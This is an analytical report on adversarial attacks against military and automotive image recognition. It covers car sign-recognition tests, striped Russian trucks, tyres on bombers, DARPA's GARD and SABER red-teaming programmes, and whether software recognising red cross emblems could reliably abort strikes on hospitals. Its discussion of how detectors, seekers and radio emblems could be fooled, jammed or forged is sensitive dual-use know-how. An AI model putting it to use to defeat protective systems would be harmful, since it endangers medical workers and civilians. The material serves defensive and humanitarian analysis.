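Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five brands, including the one they did not test, which is right only if all of a brand's models use the same system. The two teams together tested at most six cars, and neither has named the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

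The hiding attacks were also old, published between 2018 and 2022, and the team did not redesign a pattern after it failed. An attacker could buy the car and keep trying. On average, the six patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in a third of the runs, but two of them worked every time, and an attacker who had tried all six would use one of those two.

Zimmer and colleagues point out that a car's owner can watch the dashboard to see how the software reads an altered sign. An attacker learns much less this way than from a research model, because the dashboard shows only the sign the car has recognised, whereas the classifier they used to compute their physical patterns returned its confidence in every label. They also allowed up to 2,500 queries for each pattern, while every trial on a car takes a drive. An attacker could make fewer drives by computing many patterns on substitute models and testing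 only the most promising ones on the car, but neither team measured how well that would work in its car tests.

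## Reports from battlefields and military trials

No public report up to late 2026 appears to document a computed adversarial pattern in combat. The known cases of soldiers trying to deceive machine vision involve ordinary paint, tyres and decoys. According to *SABER*, a page about a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adversarial attacks in general "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". An army would have to capture an enemy's weapon before it could test patterns on it, whereas anyone can buy a car to test them on.

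### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted with bold patterns. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including its wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" camouflage that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and speed harder for submarine crews to judge.

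The explanation for the zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine comes from bloggers and outside experts. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes one blogger who called the stripes an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Another blogger named the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight.

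Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) why painting stripes on a truck might work. A striped truck no longer looks like the trucks in the training pictures, so the software may not recognise it. The painter doesn't need to know anything about the software. Laboratory results are mixed for patterns that were not computed to fool a detector. A random pattern made a detector much worse in Woo and Lee's simulation but hardly affected one in Zhang and colleagues' digital tests.

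Nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The headline on Humphreys's comments states that the stripes confuse drones, but he explains only how they could. One of the Russian bloggers thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk says that the stripes will not prevent strikes "in any way", but he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in dismissing them. Comparing the loss rates of striped and plain trucks on the same roads would be useful.

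Even if the stripes fool the software, a person may still see the truck. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote human operators still fly the drones, and that a striped truck stands out to them more than a green one. The paint may also do little against a thermal camera.

Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to be useful only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its software on pictures of the painted trucks. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images, after which Russia could change the pattern. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that software retrained too aggressively might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A red cross on a hospital roof is also a bold marking, so retraining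 the software to recognise striped trucks could conceivably put hospitals at greater risk.

### Tyres, painted outlines and decoys

In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones, but said the effect was unknown. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

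A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed its explanation. Moore described a "sort of classic unclassified example" in which tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify the plane. This supports the idea that tyres can cause errors, but Moore did not say how the United States knew Russia's intention, which models had failed, how often they had failed, or whether any missile had missed because of tyres.

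Moore was mainly concerned about how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model takes six months, an opponent can break it again the next day by putting something else on the wings. The makers of an abort function would face the same problem if opponents kept changing how they disguised or imitated emblems.

The War Zone also describes outlines of bombers that Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, and at least one submarine outline with a false tower at a naval base. The outlet inferred from the pictures that Russia meant them to fool seekers. If so, they are the field equivalent of an appearing attack. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said an inflatable F-35 would not convince an opponent with advanced algorithms unless it also imitated a real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

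Decoys have a better-documented effect in the air. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia has sent alongside its armed ones since 2024. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly, which makes it look much like an armed Shahed on radar. According to media reports cited by Maurin, decoys have made up half of the drones in these attacks. A decoy costs less than $10,000, and a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker.

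This shows that cheap imitation can be worthwhile in war, but the decoys deceive radar and the people who decide whether to fire, so they provide little evidence about image recognition. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to stress their value. But he describes their effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". The deception he saw work was a fake radio call that drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker.

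### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argues that military systems will face these attacks because opponents have the time and ability to prepare them and often control the ground where the systems operate. The examples come from laboratories or are hypothetical, so the article gives reasons to expect such attacks but does not document one in the field.

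An army with a pattern that worked would want to keep it secret, because an enemy that knew about it could retrain its software. The enemy might also not notice that it had been fooled, since a drone that flies past a disguised truck leaves no wreck, and its operator may never learn that the truck was there. A photograph of the truck would not show whether a person or a program had designed the paintwork.

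If someone thinks an army is as likely as not to have used a computed pattern, and that one such use in five would become public, the absence of a report should lower their estimate only from 50 to about 44 per cent (0.4 divided by 0.9). If they think four uses in five would become public, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. The striped trucks appeared on social media almost at once, which suggests that people would also photograph a conspicuous computed pattern, though they might take it for another kind of camouflage.

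Attackers have already used such methods against software they can test freely. In Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, the DARPA programme manager Bruce Draper says that malware makers worked out in 2017 how to fool an AI malware detector, and then attacked the vendor's customers. They could alter a file exactly as they wished and didn't have to print anything. An army that wants to hide a truck has neither advantage, and a net or a tarpaulin can provide some of the same benefit.

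### The Marines and the cardboard box

A well-known story about Marines who fooled a detector comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, Root challenged them to touch the robot undetected.

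All eight Marines evaded the model by moving in ways that its training data did not include. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. A human guard would probably have noticed the pair under the box. The Marines knew little about the model and had not computed an attack on it.

If the eight attempts were independent, a true success rate below about 69 per cent would be unlikely to produce eight successes, since 0.69⁸ is about 5 per cent. But at least four of the Marines worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent trials. The published account is one official's recollection and does not give the date, the detector's design, or how often the system detected Marines who approached normally. Six days of data from one squad is very little by current standards, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that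 the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023.

The story is still a fair warning about training data. Software trained on clean, flat emblems might miss one on a sagging tent or a torn flag, even when no one has tried to fool it.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

In February 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), using the altered stop sign as its example of the danger (DARPA, 2019). Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks. DARPA wanted GARD to produce defences against broad categories of attack, explain in theory why models are vulnerable, and test defences in more realistic scenarios.

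DARPA's *GARD* lists four public results. Armory is a platform for testing defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences for developers. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches work on object detectors in real scenes. Google's teaching materials include deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise on. These tools make it easier to find a weakness, but they do not show that any particular weapon is secure. Opponents can also use them because they are public.

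DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that GARD was ending and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against digital noise and physical patches, but the article gives no success rates. Turek also said that an attacker who knew the algorithm could sometimes make a sticker that caused software to miss a tank or mistake it for a school bus, but he did not report a test on a tank. Draper, who managed GARD, did not expect any single defence to stay perfect forever.

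DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), shifts the focus from defences to testing complete systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. SABER will pay a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack military ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. The team may combine physical patterns with hacking and electronic warfare.

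Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out how the programme will score the red team:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 4 kilometres an hour, so that P is 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.6 and the weights are equal, R is 2. The programme's goal is a 40 per cent improvement by the last of four experiments, which here means an R of 2.8. The team could achieve that by producing its attacks faster and more cheaply, without slowing the vehicle any further, so a higher R does not necessarily mean the attacks do more damage.

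In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, who manages SABER, says people have focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the sensors, communications or data. An enemy trying to defeat an abort function might find it easier to dazzle the camera or corrupt the stored list of hospitals than to compute an adversarial pattern for a roof.

SABER has only recently begun. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract of $3,888,370 with the arms company BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) adds that more contracts may follow. The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for ground vehicles, nine for drones and two to finish. If the schedule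 started with the BAE contract, the drone tests would run from about March to November 2027. They will be more relevant than the ground vehicle tests because drones can approach from any direction and rely mainly on an ordinary camera. Neither exercise includes recognising an emblem. Part of the programme is also classified, so the public may not see all the results.

### The strike on the hospital in Kunduz

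On 3 October 2015, US airstrikes destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, according to the MSF account cited in *A next generation protective emblem*. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues describe the attack as a mistake about the target and do not suggest that anyone had disguised the hospital or tampered with software.

Kunduz is therefore a reason to include the abort function, and also a case to test it against. Software that a determined opponent could fool might still prevent a mistake when no one is trying to fool it. Whether it would have prevented the mistake at Kunduz depends on what it checked.

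Checking the target against the hospital's coordinates could have prevented the strike, even at night or through smoke. The check would have failed if the weapon's list of hospitals was missing or out of date, or if the weapon had miscalculated where it was aiming. The hospital was already on a no-strike list, so the practical difficulty was getting that information to the point of attack in time.

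The hospital displayed a red crescent, according to Devitt and colleagues, but an infrared sensor might not have detected it. If the sensor had detected it, Scholz and Galliott's rule about "unexpected" emblems would have allowed the weapon to abort. The crescent would have been unexpected because the attackers did not believe they were striking a hospital.

Software could in principle have recognised hospitals without a list or an emblem, but it would have had to tell a hospital from other large buildings by its shape, its vehicles or the movement of people around it. Some of those clues may be missing at night or during fighting.

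## What has been tested on the red cross emblem and on hospitals

Nobody appears to have published a test of hiding an emblem from a detector or making a detector report one falsely. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, and a small public one could easily have gone unnoticed. The existing direct evidence covers only whether software and people can recognise an emblem when nobody is trying to deceive them.

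### A picture without error rates

Devitt and colleagues give the red cross as a simple example of what standard machine learning can recognise. Their illustration shows a mobile military hospital, with boxes drawn by the detector Faster R-CNN round tents, vehicles and the red crosses on them. When the box for a cross lies inside the box for a tent, software can conclude that the cross is on the tent. Devitt and colleagues write that this technology might have saved the lives of medical workers in Yemen.

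The picture shows that a detector trained to find red crosses can find some of them in a scene its developers chose. The paper doesn't report how many crosses the detector missed, how often it detected one that wasn't there, or at what distance it worked. A second picture, from trials by two Australian companies, shows people with a white flag or raised hands, and no error rates are given for it either.

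Even rare false reports matter because a weapon examines many images. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a cross in one image out of a thousand, and a drone films its target for ten seconds at 30 images a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 per cent. An abort function that acted on a single report would then cancel about a quarter of lawful strikes.

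Devitt and colleagues expect mistaken aborts to be infrequent but give no rate. They write that new legal restrictions related to perfidy should deal with enemies who cause them on purpose. They also suggest that developers protect training pictures and labels from tampering, avoid starting from a network from an unverified source, and hand over the training data with the finished system. These measures would make it harder to plant a weakness during training but would not stop anyone from computing a pattern that fools the finished detector.

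### Athena AI

An Australian company has turned part of the MinAI proposal into a product, Athena AI. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), its developers built on Galliott and Scholz's ideas from the start of the project in 2018. The software looks for signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants and protected symbols. When it finds one, it alerts an operator that the person or object cannot be targeted. The operator still decides, whereas an abort function would cancel the strike automatically.

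A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which people had to make difficult decisions with little information. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in human behaviour then helped the team write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. For each network, the developers record the training data, the results on footage not used in training, and the standard the network has to reach. They should have the error rates that are missing from Devitt and colleagues' picture, but the case study doesn't include any. The case study is also the developers' own account, since Bornstein co-founded the company and Scholz and Devitt worked for the research centre that helped design the system.

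The public claims about Athena's performance come from companies too. SatNews' *Breakthrough AI + computer-vision capabilities for Teal 2 drone* (2023), a company announcement, says the software recognised targets in thermal video from a drone's night flight, but it doesn't mention emblems.

Bornstein says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group assessed the software in an exercise with controllers who direct air strikes. The scenario included civilians and protected people whose roles changed as it went on. Bornstein says Athena led to faster and more lawful decisions, but gives no figures. Asked how the models handle uncertainty, "especially under adversarial conditions", Bornstein describes training in difficult environments and testing on unseen data, but mentions no test against deliberate deception.

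Bornstein also says the company can now process 4K video, which is 3,840 pixels wide, at five frames a second on small hardware. In the earlier example of a scene 350 metres wide, a two-metre cross would be about 22 pixels across in such video instead of six. But a missile flying at 250 metres a second would travel 50 metres between frames. The software would have only seven or eight frames to find the cross as the missile flew from 500 to 125 metres away.

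### The Australian Army's study of AI labels

Athena AI only advises, so a correct warning about an emblem helps only if the operator acts on it. Researchers at the University of New South Wales first studied how people respond to such labels in a small pilot with officer cadets. McLaughlin (2023) reported in *Gunning for an edge* that the pilot used Athena, which could detect red crosses and red crescents as well as weapons and vehicles.

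*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army's research centre, describes a more controlled experiment with cadets. None of its 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, showed an emblem or a hospital. Each cadet played a gunner who controlled a weapon from 500 metres away and had to protect colleagues on the ground. In each clip, a stranger appeared and produced an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in half of the clips, and a gun or a phone in the other half. The correct decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and to hold fire otherwise.

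The researchers added labels that imitated those of software such as Athena. A third of the clips had a correct label, a third had a deliberately wrong one and a third had none. In August 2024, 54 cadets watched clear clips. The labels made no difference, and the researchers suspected that the objects had been too easy to see. In September they showed darker, blurred clips to 27 other cadets. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

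| Clips | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Blurred | 69.4 | 66.7 | 72.2 |

(The paper assigns these figures to the clips with the rifle and camera alone, but their averages match its totals for all the clips.)

The labels had no statistically significant effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Treating each decision as independent gives a margin of error for the difference between two kinds of label of about 8 percentage points for the clear clips and 12 for the blurred ones.

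The cadets also had good reason to ignore the software's labels, since half of them were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. They might treat a more accurate system differently, and the researchers suggest making the software 80 per cent reliable in future experiments.

A camera with an unusual shape caused most of the errors. According to the researchers' statistical model, cadets who saw someone in military clothing with this camera and a wrong label held fire only 32 per cent of the time in the clear clips and 20 per cent in the blurred ones. The paper describes the cadets as hesitant to shoot, stating that they were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. This contradicts the result for the camera. The figures make sense if they mean that 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire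 and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were right. In that case, almost a third of the shots in the clear clips were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

The study casts more doubt on warnings shown on a screen than on an automatic abort, because an abort function would act even if nobody paid attention to a label.

### Why nobody has to run the missing test

In 2018, Scholz and Galliott described an invisible false cross and a disguised real one, but did not try to make either. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, say in one sentence that developers should harden recognition models against adversarial attacks, but they do not test a model.

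The United States does not require tests even with ordinary emblems. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and that emblems appear to be missing from military training data or treated as background. It proposes a pass-or-fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present, and suggests that the ICRC help set standards for the training data. Such a test would reveal a detector that had never learned the emblem. To find out whether the detector could also be fooled, testers would have to add patterns computed to mislead it and film entire approaches to the emblem.

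### Why a stop sign is an imperfect substitute

Without such tests, the closest evidence comes from traffic signs. A stop sign is a rigid metal plate with a standard shape and lettering, usually upright on a pole and facing the driver. The rules for the emblem, reproduced in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995), are much looser. They require the emblem to be "as large as appropriate under the circumstances" and allow people to display it on a flat surface, on flags or in any other way that suits the terrain.

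An emblem may be a half-metre sticker on an ambulance or a ten-metre sheet on a lawn. It may also be on a folded or faded flag, or on a sagging tent. A detector has to accept all these variations, as well as the red crescent and red crystal. It probably has to be more tolerant than a stop-sign detector, which could make it easier to trick into detecting an emblem that isn't there (an appearing attack). It must also distinguish the emblem from ordinary red crosses, such as the one on the flag of England.

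Other differences make attacks harder. A pattern printed on a flag would distort whenever the cloth moved, which might ruin a hiding attack. The emblem also has no constant background like the roadside pole, which Zhao and colleagues' detector had learned to associate with stop signs, so an attacker would have to design a pattern for a particular roof or allow for many. But a roof has far more space for a pattern than a road sign does. Results for stop signs could therefore overstate or understate the danger to emblems.

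*A next generation protective emblem* shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that differ mainly in the small emblems on the medics' vehicle. It also describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets and attacks them without confirmation from a human operator. The shell's sensors check an object's shape, material and temperature, and it attacks if two of the three match. A painted cross would not change any of these enough to matter, so by this description the emblem would not stop the shell from attacking the medics' vehicle.

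### How far away people can see an emblem

The ICRC tested how visible the emblems were in 1989 and 1990, with help from the Swiss armed forces. Cauderay (1990), in *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*, reports that observers in an aircraft flew further away and higher until they could no longer see the emblems with the naked eye. The observers were people and nobody tried to deceive them, so the results show what is visible without an adversarial attack.

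| Emblem | Distance | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross flag, 10 m wide | 5,000 m | 1,800 m | Not visible |
| Red cross flag, 5 m wide | 3,000 m | 1,000 m | Not recognisable |
| Red crescent flag, 3 m wide | 2,000 m | 800 m | Barely discernible |
| Red cross on an ambulance, 1 m wide | 1,000 m | Not stated | Not visible |

The observers lost sight of the two large crosses at a distance of 500 to 600 times the crosses' width. They were tested in fair weather that occurs on only about one day in five.

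The distances were short partly because the observers looked down at only about 20 degrees below the horizontal, an angle Cauderay considers normal in operations. At that angle, a flat cross five metres wide looks only about 1.7 metres deep. Emblems were somewhat easier to see from directly above.

In daylight, people on the ground could recognise emblems wider than a metre at 400 metres, the longest distance the site allowed. They could barely recognise smaller ones at 300 metres, and could identify armbands, tabards and marked helmets with certainty only at 100 metres.

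Eberlin (1982), in *The identification of medical aircraft in periods of armed conflict*, had already warned that missiles could home in on medical aircraft from too far away for anyone to see their emblems. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 1,000 metres in four seconds. If its seeker were no sharper than the naked eye, it would have less than four seconds to recognise the cross on the ambulance. A camera with a longer lens could see the cross from further away, but its narrower view might miss an emblem to one side of the target.

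### Emblems at night and in infrared

The ICRC also tested emblems on metre-wide boards, made with different paints and materials, on a dark, rainy night. Through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, most of the emblems were recognisable at up to 200 metres. The material made a large difference. One board appeared only as a shiny white surface. A fluorescent red cross sticker on an ambulance was invisible even at 50 metres, although the painted crosses on another ambulance were clear at that distance.

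A thermal camera could not detect any of the crosses or crescents on the boards, because the red and white parts were equally warm. At 50 metres it showed the boards but not the crosses. Shining car headlights on the boards to warm them only produced a bright spot. On the ambulances, heat from the engines obscured the crosses. An attacker therefore doesn't need an adversarial pattern to hide an ordinary emblem from a thermal seeker.

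The ICRC later tried making the cross from special adhesive tape. According to Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, the tape strongly reflects thermal radiation and works best when it faces the sky. A clear sky is cold, so the tape looks colder than the cloth beside it. In November 1995, an aircraft with a thermal camera flew over four flags with tape crosses, 2 to 10 metres wide, on a roof. Loye calls the results very encouraging by day and by night, although visibility depended on size and a film of dew reduced it. At sea in March 1995, the crosses on a lifeboat had been hard to identify in continuous rain and under thick cloud.

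A forger who found a version of this tape that matched the colour of a depot's roof could also use it to make a cross that was visible to a thermal seeker but not to the naked eye. This would be a real example of the invisible emblem that Scholz and Galliott imagined, and it would not need a computed pattern. Nobody appears to have tested this either. Planners with their own thermal camera could notice the cross.

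### Hospitals without an emblem

According to Chatham House, a think tank in London, armed forces sometimes leave medical units unmarked because a red cross could reveal the position of camouflaged troops. It also says that in some recent conflicts, medical organisations stopped marking their buildings, vehicles and staff because they feared the emblem attracted fire.

Neither the case study of Athena nor Devitt and colleagues' paper reports a test on unmarked hospitals. Without an emblem, software would have to use other clues, and an attacker could imitate many of them, for example by parking ambulances outside a depot.

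A weapon that checks a list of hospital coordinates does not have to recognise a hospital by its appearance, but the list can leave gaps. If it gives one point for each hospital and the weapon aborts only when its aiming point is within 50 metres of that point, the check will not cover all of a hospital 200 metres long. A wider margin would protect the rest of the hospital, but also any military target next to it. The list can also be out of date if a field hospital has moved since its position was recorded.

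Lists also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 165 schoolgirls, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*. The *New York Times* reported that internal US investigations pointed to outdated data as the reason planners had identified the school as a military base. A no-strike list with the same outdated entry would not have stopped the missile. Software looking for a red cross could have helped only if the school had displayed one.

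Devitt and colleagues quote a recommendation by the UN Secretary-General that states should keep up-to-date records of where medical staff, vehicles and buildings are. Keeping the records current requires communication during the fighting, and hospitals have to trust the people who receive their positions. The same paper cites evidence that Russian and Syrian forces deliberately attacked medical facilities, and forces like these could use the records to find targets.

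### Emblems that transmit a signal

A hospital could also identify itself by radio. Hinck and colleagues propose a sequence of checks for a permanent building. The hospital transmits a radar signal, and the weapon uses the signal and its own GPS position to locate the source. The weapon then checks a database for a protected site at that location. If there is one, the weapon sends a request to an RFID tag at the hospital, a small radio device that replies with stored data. Once it receives the reply, the weapon must abandon the attack and leave the area.

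Adversarial paint would not affect these checks, but the weapon would need several extra sensors, a connection to the database and enough time. By the paper's estimates, RFID works over distances from a few metres to about two kilometres. A weapon travelling at 250 metres a second would have eight seconds to finish the exchange and turn away if the range were two kilometres, and less than one second if it were 200 metres. Hinck and colleagues suggest that, if the weapon cannot reach the database, a person could decide. They have not built or tested the system.

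To stop forgers from imitating the signal, they propose digital certificates like those that web browsers use to check websites. An authority such as the ICRC would sign each hospital's certificate with a secret key. Weapons would carry a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. A signature check returns only "valid" or "invalid", so unlike a detector's confidence score, it doesn't show a forger how close an attempt came.

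A typical certificate is one to two kilobytes, but a passive RFID tag (one without its own power) holds only about one kilobyte, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate. Someone could also record a valid signal and broadcast it from somewhere else. To prevent this, the weapon could send a random number for the hospital to sign, and the certificate could include the hospital's position.

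A thief who took the transmitter and its key could still use them until the authority revoked the certificate. A missile launched before then would receive the revocation only if it had a working data link. Hinck and colleagues suggest that the authority could revoke all of a side's certificates if that side misused them, but its real hospitals would then lose the signal too.

Misuse by the rightful holder is harder to prevent. A signature proves that an authority approved a site, but someone could have stored rockets there since. Witnesses can photograph the abuse of a painted cross, but they can't see a radio signal. A drone may turn away because of the signal without ever reporting it to its operators. Hinck and colleagues add that misuse would be more tempting than with a painted emblem, because the signal would stop weapons automatically.

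An enemy with a stronger transmitter could also jam the hospital's signal, and the weapon would continue its attack as if the hospital were not there. Designers could make weapons abort whenever they detected jamming, but then anyone could protect a depot with a jammer.

Hinck and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement for soldiers and medics on the move. Every portable weapon would carry an RFID tag, and autonomous weapons would spare anyone without a tag. Manufacturers worldwide would have to fit tags to new and existing weapons. A fighter could gain protection by removing the tag or blocking its signal, which is much easier than computing an adversarial pattern.

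The two groups disagree about who should run such a system. Devitt and colleagues would base their message network on Whiteflag, an open standard that uses a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls and that is very hard to alter. Hinck and colleagues consider a blockchain needlessly complicated, because warring parties would still have to agree on who may issue and revoke emblems, and the ICRC already exists as a neutral authority. Whiteflag is the more developed of the two proposals. Its designers have tested it on a trial network, and Devitt and colleagues rate its technical readiness at level 5 out of 9 but say it still needs operational tests.

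The ICRC's "digital emblem" is meant to warn hackers that they have entered the computer systems of a medical facility or the Red Cross, according to JusticeInfo's *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection*. ICRC's *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022) introduces the idea as a response to the new threats medical services face when they use digital technology. The emblem would not by itself help a missile recognise a hospital. Cost could be an obstacle even to its simpler use in computer systems, since Swissinfo reports that nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost and that some organisations may be unable to afford it.

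All these signals work only if the attacker's weapons can receive them and respond. Older weapons would need new equipment, and Hinck and colleagues suggest taking them out of service if engineers can't add it. They also point out that a state could switch this function off and blame a software failure.

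## Legal and ethical analysis of recognition errors in weapons

Failing to recognise an emblem has different consequences in an abort function than in a weapon that selects its own targets. An abort function cancels a strike that a person has ordered. A weapon that selects its own targets searches an area for anything that fits a stored description, such as the shape of a military truck, and may rely on recognising emblems to spare ambulances and hospitals.

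In a hypothetical case, commanders order 1,000 strikes, ten of which would hit a marked hospital by mistake. An abort function that detects the emblem in 80 per cent of these cases cancels eight of the ten. If an enemy hides every emblem from the software, all ten go ahead, as they would have without the abort function.

Suppose an army releases drones that attack trucks, and ten ambulances drive into the area. If the software recognises eight of them, the drones hit the other two. If someone hides the emblems, the drones may hit all ten. Nobody chose any of these ambulances as a target, and the army might not have released the drones if it had not trusted the software. A recognition failure in the drones removes a safeguard against a danger that the drones created, whereas a failure of the abort function leaves hospitals with the risk they already faced.

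The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) deals only with autonomous weapons, meaning those that select their own targets. It excludes weapons that lock on to a target someone has already defined. Its analysis therefore covers abort functions only where it explains rules that apply to every attack.

The ICRC points out that the user of a target-selecting weapon probably won't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The danger depends on the description the weapon uses to identify targets. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of a military submarine, but a truck full of fleeing civilians may look just like a civilian truck that soldiers are using.

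Scholz and Galliott claim that sabotage can cause a humanitarian disaster only if the attacking side has already misjudged the target. This is true of an abort function, which acts after a person has chosen the target, but not of a weapon that selects its own targets, because sabotage could lead it to attack an ambulance that no one has assessed.

Some critics reject weapons that select their own targets, however well they recognise emblems. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest article on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) argues that the decision to end a life requires a conscience and that talk of acceptable risk hides this. The objection does not apply to an abort function, which can only stop an attack that a person has decided to make.

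### Whether a fallible abort function still saves lives

Scholz and Galliott's argument does not require perfect software. An abort function that recognised only one emblem in five would still save two of the ten hospitals in the example, and the other eight would be no worse off. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes a similar point, arguing that the defence of autonomous weapons depends on whether fewer people die than would have died otherwise, not on whether the weapons reach a fixed level of compliance with the law.

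Scholz and Galliott go further and say that countermeasures do not weaken the moral imperative to fit the software, but this is too strong. If an enemy's countermeasures cut the number of hospitals the software saves from eight to two, the reason for fitting it is weaker, even if some reason remains. The army might then save more lives by spending the money on keeping its list of hospitals up to date.

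The argument also assumes that people will behave the same way after an army installs the software. But commanders might check targets less carefully, fighters might learn to imitate emblems, and armies might switch off software that is easy to fool.

### When less careful checking cancels the benefit

Güneysu (2026) argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* that soldiers acquire many military virtues through repeated practice, and that autonomous weapons will make them slacken and lose those virtues over time, which Güneysu calls moral deskilling. The effect might be smaller with an abort function, because people still make the decision to strike, but planners who expect the weapon to catch their mistakes have less reason to look for them.

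Scholz and Galliott also warn that operators may come to rely on more complex systems for difficult decisions, and that the operators' own moral skills may deteriorate. They think their simpler design avoids this problem because "normal military targeting processes" keep its risks under control. But those processes would suffer if commanders checked less.

Let M₀ be the number of mistaken orders without the software, M₁ the number with it, and d the share of mistaken strikes that the software cancels. The software reduces the number of mistaken strikes only if

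M₁ × (1 − d) < M₀

The table uses invented numbers and starts from ten mistaken orders in every 1,000.

| Share of mistaken strikes cancelled | Hospitals hit if commanders are as careful as before | Mistaken orders at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 50 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10.5 |

If the software works well, commanders would have to make five times as many mistakes before it did more harm than good. If an enemy has learned to hide most emblems from it, an increase of about 5 per cent in commanders' mistakes is enough. The worst case is an army that believes its software works well when opponents can already hide most emblems from it.

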